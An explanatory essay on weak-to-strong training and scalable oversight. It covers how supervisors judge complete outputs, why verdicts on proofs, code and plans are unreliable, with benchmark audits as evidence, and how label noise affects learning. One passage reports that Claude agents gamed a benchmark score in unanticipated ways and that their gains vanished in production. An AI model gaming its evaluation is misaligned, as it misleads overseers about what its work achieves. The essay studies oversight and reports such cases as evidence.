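# How weak-to-strong training depends on a supervisor who can judge complete outputs

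## Supervising a model by judging its outputs

In weak-to-strong training, an AI model learns from the guidance of a person or another model that is less capable at the task than it is. The less capable person or model is the *weak supervisor*, and the model being trained is the *strong student*. Researchers study this arrangement because they expect it to become common. For example, anyone who trains a model to write proofs or software better than people can is a weak supervisor.

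A large language model gets most of its abilities from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of documents. The pretrained model continues text well but does not readily follow instructions. Developers therefore *finetune* it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples or scores that bring out the behaviour they want. A person or another model has to determine, case by case, which behaviour that is.

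### How a judgement becomes a training signal

The simplest signal is a label. For example, the supervisor reads a science question with a proposed answer and marks the answer correct or incorrect. The student gives its own probability that the answer is correct, and its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the supervisor's label. If the student gives "correct" a probability of 0.9, the penalty is about 0.11 if the supervisor agrees and about 2.30 if the supervisor marks the answer incorrect. Training adjusts the student's parameters, the numbers inside the model, to reduce the average penalty.

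A soft label is a probability in place of a yes or no. If the supervisor is 70 per cent sure that the answer is correct, the student's penalty is 0.7 times the penalty under the label "correct" plus 0.3 times the penalty under the label "incorrect". This total is lowest when the student also gives a probability of 0.7. Soft labels pass on the supervisor's doubt, which helps if the supervisor is less sure about the examples it is more likely to get wrong.

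In a preference comparison, the supervisor sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. A final verdict is a pass, a fail or a score on a finished piece of work, and a developer can use it directly as a training reward. A *whole-output verdict* is any single judgement the supervisor makes on a complete answer, whether a label, a score or a preference.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of finetuning chat assistants when weak-to-strong research began, starts from preference comparisons. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied it to a task small enough to follow from end to end. They took posts from the discussion site Reddit and collected summaries of fewer than 48 tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one). Paid labelers read each post with two summaries and chose the better summary.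 The researchers then trained a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. It gives every summary of a post a number r, and its penalty on one comparison is

loss = −log σ( r(chosen summary) − r(rejected summary) )

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose the reward model scores the chosen summary one point above the rejected one. Then σ(1) is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. Had the labeler chosen the other summary, the same two scores would have cost 1.31, and training would have pushed them towards the opposite order.

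In the last step, the summarising model wrote new summaries, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring summaries more likely. The researchers subtracted a penalty from the score for drifting from the starting model, partly to keep the summaries similar to those the reward model had been trained on. The model received one reward for each complete summary and none for individual words or sentences. People preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the human-written reference summaries 61 per cent of the time, against 43 per cent for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate such references.

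The formula includes the labeler's choice but has no term for the quality of a summary. If the labeler chose the worse summary, the calculation is the same except that the sign is reversed.

Stiennon and colleagues put much of their effort into the labelers. In an earlier project, labelers had given high ratings to summaries that the researchers thought were fairly poor. This time the team gave labelers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored their agreement with the researchers throughout. On a sample of comparisons, labelers agreed with researchers 77 per cent of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73 per cent. That is about as much agreement as the task allows, because the researchers defined a good summary as one they judged to be good. The *ground truth*, meaning the correct label whether or not the supervisor knows it, was therefore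 itself a matter of careful human opinion. By contrast, whether a mathematical proof has a gap doesn't depend on how many readers approve of it.

### A short summary and a million lines of code

All of these signals assume that the supervisor can tell a good complete output from a bad one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) says that RLHF is very effective when human evaluators can tell whether the model's behaviour is good or bad. It adds that imitation learning, in which people write model answers for the student to copy, also assumes high-quality supervision. Using a machine as the judge does not obviously remove the assumption. The paper points out that Constitutional AI, in which a model supplies much of the feedback, still includes an initial phase of RLHF.

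The assumption that a supervisor can judge complete outputs is plausible for Reddit summaries, because a reader can compare a post with its one- or two-sentence summary in a minute. Burns and colleagues give a contrasting example of a hypothetical assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. A human evaluator could not reliably tell whether the code does what the user intended, whether it is safe to run, or whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly.

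If reading a line takes ten seconds, reading a million-line program once takes about 2,800 hours, or well over a year of full-time work. A preference comparison requires two such programs. Stiennon and colleagues collected almost 65,000 comparisons. Finding faults is harder than reading, since a fault may lie in how two distant parts of the program interact.

The example was hypothetical in 2023 but no longer is. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin) describes how the software company Cursor ran hundreds of AI agents at once on a single project, where they wrote over a million lines of code. *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reported on a web browser that Cursor's agents built during a week without human intervention. The company's chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote that it "kind of works". A person can reach a similar verdict on the whole output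 by opening a few web pages, but that doesn't establish whether the code is safe to run.

People can judge a good deal of work that they could not have produced. Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team behind the 2023 experiments, roughly estimates this gap in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*. In work on InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, the gap between what a general pool of workers could write and what they could evaluate corresponded to a factor of roughly 100 to 1,000 in pretraining compute. So a supervisor can still be a sound judge after the student surpasses the supervisor's ability to do the work. The difficulty starts later, when the student surpasses the supervisor's ability to evaluate that work.

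### The weak-to-strong experiment

Once nobody can check a model's outputs, nobody can check whether its training worked either. Burns and colleagues avoided this problem by using a small model in place of the human supervisor, on tasks whose correct answers they already knew. The experiment has three steps.

1. Train a weak supervisor. The researchers split a dataset in half and finetune a small pretrained model on the correct labels of the first half. That model then labels the second half, mistakes included.
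2. Train a strong student. They finetune a larger pretrained model on the small model's labels.
3. Train a ceiling. They finetune the same large model on correct labels, and take its score as a measure of what the model can do on the task when the supervision is good.

A test set with known answers then gives a score for each of the three. The models came from the GPT-4 family, spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute, and worked on three kinds of task. The first used 22 language datasets, which the researchers turned into yes-or-no questions. A multiple-choice item became several question-and-answer pairs, each either correct or incorrect, and the weak supervisor supplied soft labels. The second used chess puzzles, where the weak label was the one move that the small model ranked highest. The third used the comparison data behind ChatGPT's reward models, where the label was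 the small model's probability that one complete response was better than another.

The student may not outperform its supervisor, because it is trained to match the supervisor's labels, and matching them perfectly would mean reproducing every error. The hope is that a strong pretrained model already represents the task well, so the weak labels only have to indicate which of its abilities to use. If the student does outperform the supervisor, the result is called *weak-to-strong generalization*. Burns and colleagues found it in nearly every setting they tried, though the effect was weak in reward modeling.

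A small model is an imperfect stand-in for a person, and Burns and colleagues give two reasons why their setup may make the method look better than it is. First, the large models had already read a great deal of human-level text about similar tasks, so their knowledge was perhaps unusually easy to bring out, and knowledge beyond the human level may be harder to reach. Second, future models will probably be very good at predicting what a human would say, which would make a human's mistakes easier to learn to copy than the small model's were in this experiment. The experiment also stops at measuring the reward model's accuracy, whereas RLHF would go on to train an assistant against that reward model.

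To compare results across tasks, Burns and colleagues defined the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

PGR = (student score − supervisor score) / (ceiling score − supervisor score)

Suppose the weak supervisor scores 60 per cent, the student trained on its labels scores 72, and the same model trained on ground truth scores 80. The student gained 12 of a possible 20 points, so the PGR is 12/20, or 0.6. A PGR of 0 means that the student does no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means that training on the weak labels worked as well as training on correct ones. The PGR is negative if the student does worse than its supervisor.

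PGR is a ratio, so it doesn't measure the size of the gap. Scores of 78, 79.2 and 80 also give a PGR of 0.6, but a one-point error in measuring the student's score would then change PGR by 0.5, compared with 0.05 in the first case. PGR also requires ground truth, both to train the ceiling model and to score all three models, so a researcher can compute it on a benchmark but not for the million lines of code.

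Researchers were still using PGR in 2026. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* reports that two of the company's staff spent seven days on four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 with small open models. A group of Claude agents then worked on the same problem for five more days and reached 0.97. The agents had a score to improve because the answers were known. In its technical write-up, Anthropic calls such problems "outcome-gradable" and says that the agents also gamed the score in ways the team had not anticipated. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the results then disappeared in production.

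### Better learning or better labels

Weak-to-strong generalization takes the supervisor's poor labels as given and tries to learn well from them. The other main response to a weak supervisor is *scalable oversight*, which aims for better labels by helping the supervisor judge a stronger system accurately. For instance, two models can argue opposite sides in front of the judge, a model can point out flaws in an answer, or a task can be broken into parts. Ansh's *Scalable oversight and weak-to-strong generalization* compares both approaches with ordinary machine learning, which relies heavily on a labeler more capable than the model. Scalable oversight tries to restore that condition by strengthening the overseer, while weak-to-strong generalization accepts that the condition has failed and tries to improve how the student learns, perhaps by changing the training objective.

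*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) lists weak-to-strong generalization as one of several scalable oversight protocols, while *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) treats the two as contrasting aims. The narrower usage of "scalable oversight", which excludes weak-to-strong generalization, is more helpful here because the two approaches fail in different places. Scalable oversight fails when the labels are still wrong, whereas weak-to-strong generalization starts with labels known to be flawed and fails when the student learns the wrong thing from them.

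They have more in common in what the supervisor does. Leike lists ways of combining them, and most begin with a person's judgement. In one, people compare answers with the help of an AI assistant, and a strong model learns to generalise from their preferences. In another, people judge debates, and a strong model learns to extend their judgements to new debates. In Ansh's similar example, a rater asks a model to criticise both of its responses, picks the better one, and states how confident the choice is, so that the reward model can learn from the confident choices alone. The rater has more help and can express doubt, but still has to choose between two complete answers.

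Breaking a task into parts looks like the best alternative to judging complete outputs. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a protocol that uses people's judgements of easier subtasks to evaluate the main task. Each judgement covers less, but someone still has to judge each subtask correctly, and the subtasks have to add up to the whole task.

Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* that although the two lines of research have different goals, many existing methods in both require the weak supervisor to provide labels, soft labels, preferences or final judgements over complete answers. When the task is beyond the supervisor, they write, that signal can be noisy, incomplete or systematically wrong. They propose having the supervisor comment on how to revise an answer instead of judging it. The summaries of 2020 show that requiring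 such judgements does no harm while the judge is good. For tasks that nobody can evaluate, Leike says that applying weak-to-strong generalization is to some extent a "leap of faith on generalization", and that he is not a fan of taking it.

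## Why verdicts on complete proofs, programs and plans are unreliable

Verdicts start to go wrong well before tasks become too hard for anyone to evaluate. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, and the next day it withdrew three of them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) attributes the withdrawals to a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. Any mathematician can see that a sign is wrong once someone points to it, but it is hard to notice in a long calculation that otherwise looks fine.

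A proof with one wrong essential step fails, however good the other steps are, so a reader who overlooks that step can wrongly accept the whole proof. Programs are often like this too, since a single flaw can let an attacker in. Overlooking a clumsy phrase in a summary matters less, because the phrase makes the summary only slightly worse and the reader's opinion of the whole is still roughly accurate.

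A *verifier* decides whether an output is correct. It may be a person, a model, a set of tests or a proof-checking program. A verifier makes a *false acceptance* when it approves a wrong output and a *false rejection* when it rejects a correct one.

### How checking errors add up

Suppose a proof has 40 steps and a reader judges each step correctly 98 per cent of the time. If the reader's mistakes are independent, the chance of judging every step correctly is 0.98^40, or about 45 per cent. To raise that chance to 90 per cent, the reader would have to be right about 99.7 per cent of the time on each step. With 400 steps and the original 98 per cent, the chance of making no mistakes falls to about 1 in 3,200.

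A mistake in checking doesn't always produce a wrong verdict. If the proof is correct, the only possible mistake is a false alarm, and one is enough to reject the proof. In the simple model, a reader who raises a false alarm on 2 per cent of sound steps would therefore reject a correct 40-step proof 55 per cent of the time. If the proof has exactly one wrong step, the reader would accept it only by missing that step, which on these numbers happens at most 2 per cent of the time.

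In practice, a reader is probably more likely to approve a faulty proof than to reject a sound one. A reader who objects to a sound step goes back to it, perhaps asks the author, and drops the objection, but a missed fault gets no second look because the reader doesn't know about it. The 2 per cent is also an average over mostly routine steps, whereas the faults that survive an author's own checks tend to look right. If the reader misses 30 per cent of those faults, they approve close to 30 per cent of the proofs that contain a single fault, even if they judge the other 39 steps perfectly.

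The assumption that mistakes are independent is also doubtful. Someone who has misunderstood a definition will misjudge every step that uses it. When mistakes cluster like this, more than 45 per cent of readings will be free of mistakes, but a second opinion is worth less. If two readers each miss 30 per cent of faults independently, they will both miss only 9 per cent. If they share a misunderstanding, they may both miss the same 30 per cent.

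### What an approval is worth

Even if we know how often a judge makes each kind of error, we can't yet tell how far to trust an approval. That also depends on how many of the answers were correct in the first place. Let p be the share of answers that are correct, a the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and b the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. Then

share of accepted answers that are correct = p·a / ( p·a + (1 − p)·b )

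Suppose a judge accepts 95 per cent of correct answers and 40 per cent of wrong ones. If 300 of 1,000 answers are correct, the judge accepts 285 correct answers and 280 wrong ones, so about half of the approved answers are correct. If only 100 are correct, a judge with the same error rates accepts 95 correct answers and 360 wrong ones, so about a fifth of the approved answers are correct.

The table gives the share of approved answers that are correct for two judges, both of whom accept 95 per cent of correct answers.

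| Share of all answers that are correct | Judge accepts 40% of wrong answers | Judge accepts 5% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 95% |
| 30% | 50% | 89% |
| 10% | 21% | 68% |
| 2% | 5% | 28% |

Rejections are more reliable than approvals here. In the example with 300 correct answers, the more lenient judge rejects 435 answers, only 15 of which are correct.

An approval multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by a/b, which is about 2.4 for the lenient judge. Suppose one answer in ten is correct and a developer wants nine approvals in ten to be right. The ratio must then be 81, so a judge who accepts 95 per cent of correct answers can accept only about 1.2 per cent of wrong ones. Harder tasks make approvals less reliable because fewer answers are correct and the wrong ones are harder to recognise. A model trained on the approvals may also learn to produce the kind of wrong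 answer that the judge accepts.

Measuring b is difficult too, because someone has to collect wrong answers and know they are wrong without relying on the supervisor's verdict. That may be impossible on the tasks where a weak supervisor most needs to know b.

### Programs: tests and reviewers

People usually judge a program by running tests rather than reading all of it. Tests execute the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, uses such tests to judge AI models. Each task comes from a real problem report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model is given the report and the code as it stood at the time, but none of the tests, and writes a fix. The fix passes if it satisfies the tests that came with the human programmer's fix, plus older tests that check the rest of the program.

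The first version of SWE-bench had known defects, so in 2024 OpenAI worked with software engineers to review 1,699 of the benchmark's tasks. Three experts examined each task independently, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Many faulty tasks survived this review, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). At least six engineers examined each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found material faults in the tests or description of about 82 of these tasks (59.4 per cent).

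In 35.5 per cent of the 138 tasks, the tests require implementation details that the description doesn't mention. One task is to change a program that draws diagrams of Python code. Its tests import a function called get_annotation, which the description doesn't mention, so a working solution that uses any other name fails immediately. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests check for features or fixes that the description doesn't request. A task from the mathematics library SymPy describes one defect, but the original programmer had fixed three, and the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described defect but failed the tests for the other two.

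These are all false rejections, partly because of how OpenAI chose the tasks. If a task's tests are too lax, o3 would tend to pass it, and the task would then not be among the 138. The audit therefore doesn't measure how often the tests accept bad code. The 59.4 per cent also doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks are about 16 per cent of the 500, which is the minimum share that is faulty.

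OpenAI did find some misleading passes. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had classed as almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter named edit_only, which the task description does not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the release notes of Django, the project the task concerns, so the pass was not evidence of programming skill.

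OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, to other developers and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains why. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. After AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken, or 27.4 per cent of the benchmark. In a separate review, five software engineers examined each flagged task and formed a view before they saw the machine's analysis. They counted 249 broken tasks, or 34.1 per cent.

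This time the company also looked for tests so lax that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark and the agents in only 4.1 per cent, the largest difference between the two groups. The gap makes sense because a test that is too strict produces a visible failure to investigate, whereas to spot a lax test someone has to think of the missing check.

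OpenAI reports that the best models' pass rate on these 731 tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, a model must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 10 per cent of the benchmark. Lax tests, lucky guesses or copying could explain these passes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. The LessWrong post *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit of the whole set, which found 15 to 24 per cent of tasks unsolvable. This lower figure counts ambiguous tasks and over-strict tests but not lax tests.

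Experts had reviewed SWE-bench Verified to remove faults of this kind. A developer who uses tests from ordinary software projects as a training signal has no reason to expect fewer faults. Programmers wrote those tests to confirm one particular change, not to define every acceptable solution.

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed one mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. Its engineers submit work as pull requests, packages of changes that colleagues can review before they join the main program. In June 2025 the chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer using AI. By the end of the study, AI tools were writing about 90 per cent of pull requests. The number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025, and the number of people reviewing them 1.5-fold. The median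 pull request had also grown, from 35 changed lines to 61.

The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share that received a written comment from a person also fell, from about 39 to 21 per cent. Throughout the period, about half received an approval with no comment. Such an approval is a verdict on the whole output, and nobody can tell from it how long the reviewer spent on the code.

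It is less clear whether worse code got through. The share of changes that undid earlier ones declined slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that such short-term measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. The company's acceptance rate for pull requests stayed flat, but that is weak evidence, since reviewers who have become more lenient will accept more good code and more bad code. The study measures how much attention reviewers gave but does not directly measure how often they were wrong.

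### Proofs: graders and answer keys

Ordinary mathematical proofs have no tests to run, so a reader has to follow the argument. First Proof is a project in which mathematicians set research-level problems for AI systems. OpenAI tried the pilot round and acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review.

For the next round, the organisers paid expert graders, who met at Harvard for two days of intensive reviewing. Such a review normally takes half a year or more, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, called the grading "kind of a painful, thankless task". The graders counted a proof as basically correct if its flaws were minor and probably easy to repair, which is roughly the standard for a journal to accept a paper with minor revisions. Some answers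 were borderline, and the best system's score was given as "six or seven" out of ten.

Specialists who had set aside two days for grading still left one problem in ten undecided. Their error rate is unknown because there was no answer key to compare them with, but their indecision shows how much a verdict on a proof can depend on a guess about whether its flaws can be repaired. In October, OpenAI lost three manuscripts because of a wrong sign, which sounds like a minor flaw.

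FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, does not require anyone to grade arguments. Every problem has one final answer, often a whole number, and a computer can easily compare the model's answer with a stored one. But a human mathematician supplies the stored answer, and a typical problem takes a specialist several hours, while the hardest take days.

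Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, all of which expert mathematicians had written and vetted. People then reviewed the problems thoroughly, and the corrected set appeared on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) states that the update addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems. Of the 350 problems, Epoch corrected 135 and removed 12. Errors were no more common in the most difficult problems (19 of 50) than in the rest (128 of 300).

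Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of Epoch's announcements, reports that scores rose after the corrections while the ranking of models stayed broadly the same. This suggests that the errors had mostly caused false rejections, as one would expect from a faulty answer key. When the key is wrong, every correct answer fails, and a wrong answer passes only if it matches the key, which is unlikely unless the model made the same mistake as the mathematician.

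A new theorem has no answer key. The manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 are the largest case so far, with 722 documents in 372 families of related results. Besides the three it withdrew, OpenAI revised another fourteen, with changes that included repaired proofs and corrected claims, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). OpenAI credits an internal audit with finding the faults, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that outside experts detected the error behind the withdrawals. The seventeen manuscripts are 2.4 per cent of the total, but that figure only includes faults found within about two days.

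By late November about 42 per cent of the main results had a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or correctable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the more than half that have no Lean proof. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in number theory, his own field. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had formal verification. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems, so even someone well placed to judge it could not reach a verdict.

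By OpenAI's own estimate, the model's average result took the equivalent of about three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro. Other mathematicians are now also working with AI. In Epoch AI's *AI in math*, the share of new mathematics preprints that acknowledge using AI rises from 4 per cent in April 2026 to 25 per cent in August. Some of that increase may come from authors becoming more willing to admit using AI.

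### What a proof checker settles

To use Lean, an author writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof as code. A program then checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. It applies the same rules to step 400 as to step 1, so checking errors don't accumulate over a long proof unless the program itself has a bug. If the program accepts the proof, the formal statement follows from the definitions and the axioms.

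The program can't check that the formal statement matches what its author meant. For example, when Polu (2022) answered questions online about OpenAI's early work on formal proofs, a reader noticed that one line in an algebra problem specified the function f where it should have specified g. Polu agreed that the typo made the problem much easier, but said the model's proof was still valid for the statement as written. Student contractors had translated the problems into Lean, and he said this was not their first such mistake.

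On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. Proving existence is one part of a Clay Mathematics Institute prize problem. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Peter Woit argues that the Lean code proves only "weak existence". The official problem description does not accept weak existence as a solution unless the solver also establishes further properties of the theory. If Woit is right, the company's claim is misleading even if the proof is flawless. Lean cannot settle the matter, because someone has to know the subject well enough to compare what the code proves with what the problem requires.

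A formal proof may also differ from the written proof it accompanies. In September 2026, OpenAI published a paper with a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, along with Lean code for the results. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared the two and reported in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) that the paper makes stronger claims in places than the Lean code proves. For instance, the code often needs stricter conditions on the derivatives of functions than the corresponding results in the paper do. The Lean code therefore does not guarantee that the written proof is correct.

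This probably doesn't invalidate the result. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, but a different one from the paper's, and OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. The code can be relied on to show whether the theorem is true, but mathematicians who want to learn the method will read the paper, which nobody has verified.

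*Unit* (2026), a paper about a new proof-checking tool, discusses an argument from Hansen's team that no computation can guarantee in general that the code matches the text. The tool lets a reader line up parts of a formal proof, such as its named constructions and the lemmas it applies, with a detailed written proof. Its documentation describes agreement between the two as local evidence only.

So the proof checker leaves less for the human judge to do. OpenAI's written account of the Yang–Mills result runs to 1,147 pages, and the company gave it to a committee of five physicists. *The Shepherds Release the Flock* describes the committee's published assessments of the pure Yang–Mills material as mainly a check that the Lean code agrees with the claims in ordinary language. The public leaderboard for formal proofs on Lean's website divides the work the same way. A computer verifies every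 submitted solution, and each new problem statement goes through careful review before the organisers accept it. The human judge still has to assess a few definitions and a theorem correctly, though these are much easier to read than a thousand pages of argument.

### Plans: outcomes that come late or never

Jin and colleagues list plans alongside proofs and code as outputs that weaker judges may be unable to verify fully. A proof is already valid or invalid when the judge reads it, but whether a plan will work depends on events that have not happened yet.

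Waiting to see how a plan turns out is often not a practical way to check the judge's verdict. If a company asks a model for a ten-year research strategy, the result arrives far too late to help train that model. Some plans never get a result, such as a plan for an emergency that doesn't occur. A plan that the judge rejects usually has no result either, because nobody carries it out. A supervisor may therefore eventually learn how many approved plans failed (the false acceptances in the earlier calculation), but will almost never learn how many rejected plans would have succeeded (the false rejections).

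Even when a plan's outcome does arrive, it depends partly on luck. Suppose plan A would succeed 60 per cent of the time and plan B 50 per cent, and someone tries each once. There is a 30 per cent chance that only A succeeds and a 20 per cent chance that only B does. The other half of the time, both succeed or both fail, and the trial doesn't show which plan is better. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, a researcher would have to run each plan nearly 400 times. That is feasible for a plan to win a board game, but not for a plan to reorganise a company.

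The productivity drive that He and colleagues studied was a plan to reach a numerical target within twelve months. Output barely changed when the chief technology officer announced the goal, so anyone who judged the plan over the next few weeks would have seen little effect. The company reached the target in the tenth month, but the researchers still could not say exactly how much of the gain AI had caused. Pull requests per developer had risen 2.09-fold, and the researchers' main estimate of the part associated with each developer's own adoption and use of AI is 1.46-fold. The target also did not measure the decline in human review or the value of the extra code. This was a favourable case for judging a plan by its result, since there was one agreed measure and 28 months of records, but a fair judge would still be unsure of the verdict.

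Verdicts on research plans have the same problem on a smaller scale. The Claude agents described earlier recovered nearly all of a performance gap on a benchmark, but the gain reportedly vanished in production. The benchmark score was an early verdict that poorly predicted performance in production, which was the outcome that mattered.

### Is checking easier than producing?

Many people would reply that a judge doesn't need to be as capable as the author, because checking is easier than producing. Everyday experience supports this, as does Leike's estimate of the gap between what people can write and what they can evaluate. Computer science has clear examples too, such as factoring. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but confirming that 83 and 97 work takes one multiplication.

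A number's proposed factors are easy to check because the answer includes its own evidence. Many claims about complete outputs don't. An input that triggers a security flaw confirms that a program has one, but no single run can confirm that the program has none, because that claim covers every possible input. Approval usually requires ruling out flaws in this way, so it is often easy to justify a rejection and hard to justify an approval, even for the same program and the same judge.

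The reply is strongest for short answers that a computer can compare with a correct one. An OpenAI researcher named Hsu told Scientific American that reasoning models used to be very good at tasks that are easy to verify, such as mathematics problems with one correct number. Hsu added that the tasks people want help with have more nuance, and that an answer may be mostly correct but contain some errors. Even in the easy case, somebody first has to produce the correct number, and experts got many of the FrontierMath problems wrong.

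The reply holds almost completely for the steps of a formal proof. Someone who knows the field must still check the statement, though this is usually far easier than finding the proof. Software tests run quickly and use few resources once they exist. But writing tests that accept every good solution and no bad one is itself a production task, and the two SWE-bench audits show how often professionals fail at it.

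For proofs in ordinary language, checking may no longer even take less time than finding the proof. OpenAI's model needed the equivalent of about three hours per result, while the review of a typical proof takes half a year or more. This comparison overstates the model's advantage, because most of the half-year is waiting and the three hours exclude the problems on which the model failed, which number in the thousands by OpenAI's own count. Still, mathematicians can no longer count on a proof taking much longer to find than to referee, as it used to.

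The reply that checking is easier than producing compares two tasks for the same person, but weak-to-strong training requires a weak supervisor to check what a stronger student produced. A supervisor who can check harder proofs than they can write can keep up only until the student has improved enough. A large volume of work can make the supervisor fall behind sooner. At the company that He and colleagues studied, a pull request was presumably still quicker to review than to write by hand, but the reviewers fell behind.

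The argument that checking is easier than producing applies least to plans. Parts of a plan are easy to check, such as whether the budget adds up or whether two deadlines clash. But the main question is whether the plan will work, and to answer it the judge has to predict how customers, rivals or a new technology will behave. The planner had to make the same predictions, and a planner who is better at them can't give the judge a quick way to check them. Someone who factors 8,051 can, because the judge only has to multiply 83 by 97.

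## What random and systematic label errors do to a learner

A supervisor who gets 80 per cent of labels right can train a student that gets nearly everything right, stays at 80 per cent, or does worse than the supervisor, depending on which items the supervisor gets wrong.

With *random label noise*, the supervisor is equally likely to mislabel any item. A *systematic error* follows a pattern in the inputs or answers, such as approving every proof that skips a certain kind of step. Many real supervisors make errors that fall between the two. They may wrongly accept more often than they wrongly reject, or make more mistakes on harder items.

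### Random errors leave the ranking intact

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, introduced the standard model of random label noise. They imagine a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers from the results of luggage inspections. Inspectors sometimes overlook a smuggler's stash, or blame an ordinary traveller for goods that someone else hid in their bag. In their model, each label is wrong with the same probability η, regardless of who the traveller is or whether other labels are wrong.

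Suppose a developer has several candidate models and can only compare them with these noisy labels. Let e be a candidate's true error, the share of items it gets wrong. With two possible labels, a candidate disagrees with the supervisor in two situations. Either the candidate is wrong and the label is right, which happens with probability e(1 − η), or the candidate is right and the label is wrong, which happens with probability (1 − e)η. If both are wrong, they agree. Therefore

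measured error = e(1 − η) + (1 − e)η = η + (1 − 2η) × e

If η is 0.2, a candidate with a true error of 5 per cent has a measured error of 23 per cent, and a candidate with a true error of 15 per cent has a measured error of 29 per cent. If η is 0.4, the measured errors are 41 and 43 per cent. The better candidate still has the lower measured error, because 1 − 2η is positive whenever η is below one half. At one half, every candidate has a measured error of 50 per cent and the labels contain no information.

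A perfect candidate has a measured error of η, which is the lowest possible. Given enough labels, a student that fits them as closely as any candidate can will therefore be more accurate than the supervisor.

Noise shrinks the measured gap between two candidates to 1 − 2η of its true size, so a developer needs more labels to detect it. In the example, a true gap of 10 points became 6 points at η = 0.2 and 2 points at η = 0.4. Because sampling error falls with the square root of the number of labels, the number needed grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2η)². Compared with noiseless labels, a developer needs about 1.6 times as many at η = 0.1, 2.8 times at 0.2, 25 times at 0.4 and 2,500 times at 0.49.

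Angluin and Laird turned this into a guarantee. In the form that Diochnos (2026) gives in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, a learner has N candidates, one of which is perfect, and picks the one that disagrees least with m noisy labels. Its choice has a true error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

m ≥ 2 ln(2N/δ) / ( ε² (1 − 2η)² )

With 1,000 candidates and both ε and δ at 0.05, the formula gives about 23,500 labels at η = 0.2 and 212,000 at η = 0.4. These numbers are higher than necessary, and Laird later found a bound that grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε². But *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) proves a lower bound with the same noise factor, 1/(1 − 2η)², so a better proof could not remove it. This lower bound holds even for learners that run on a quantum computer.

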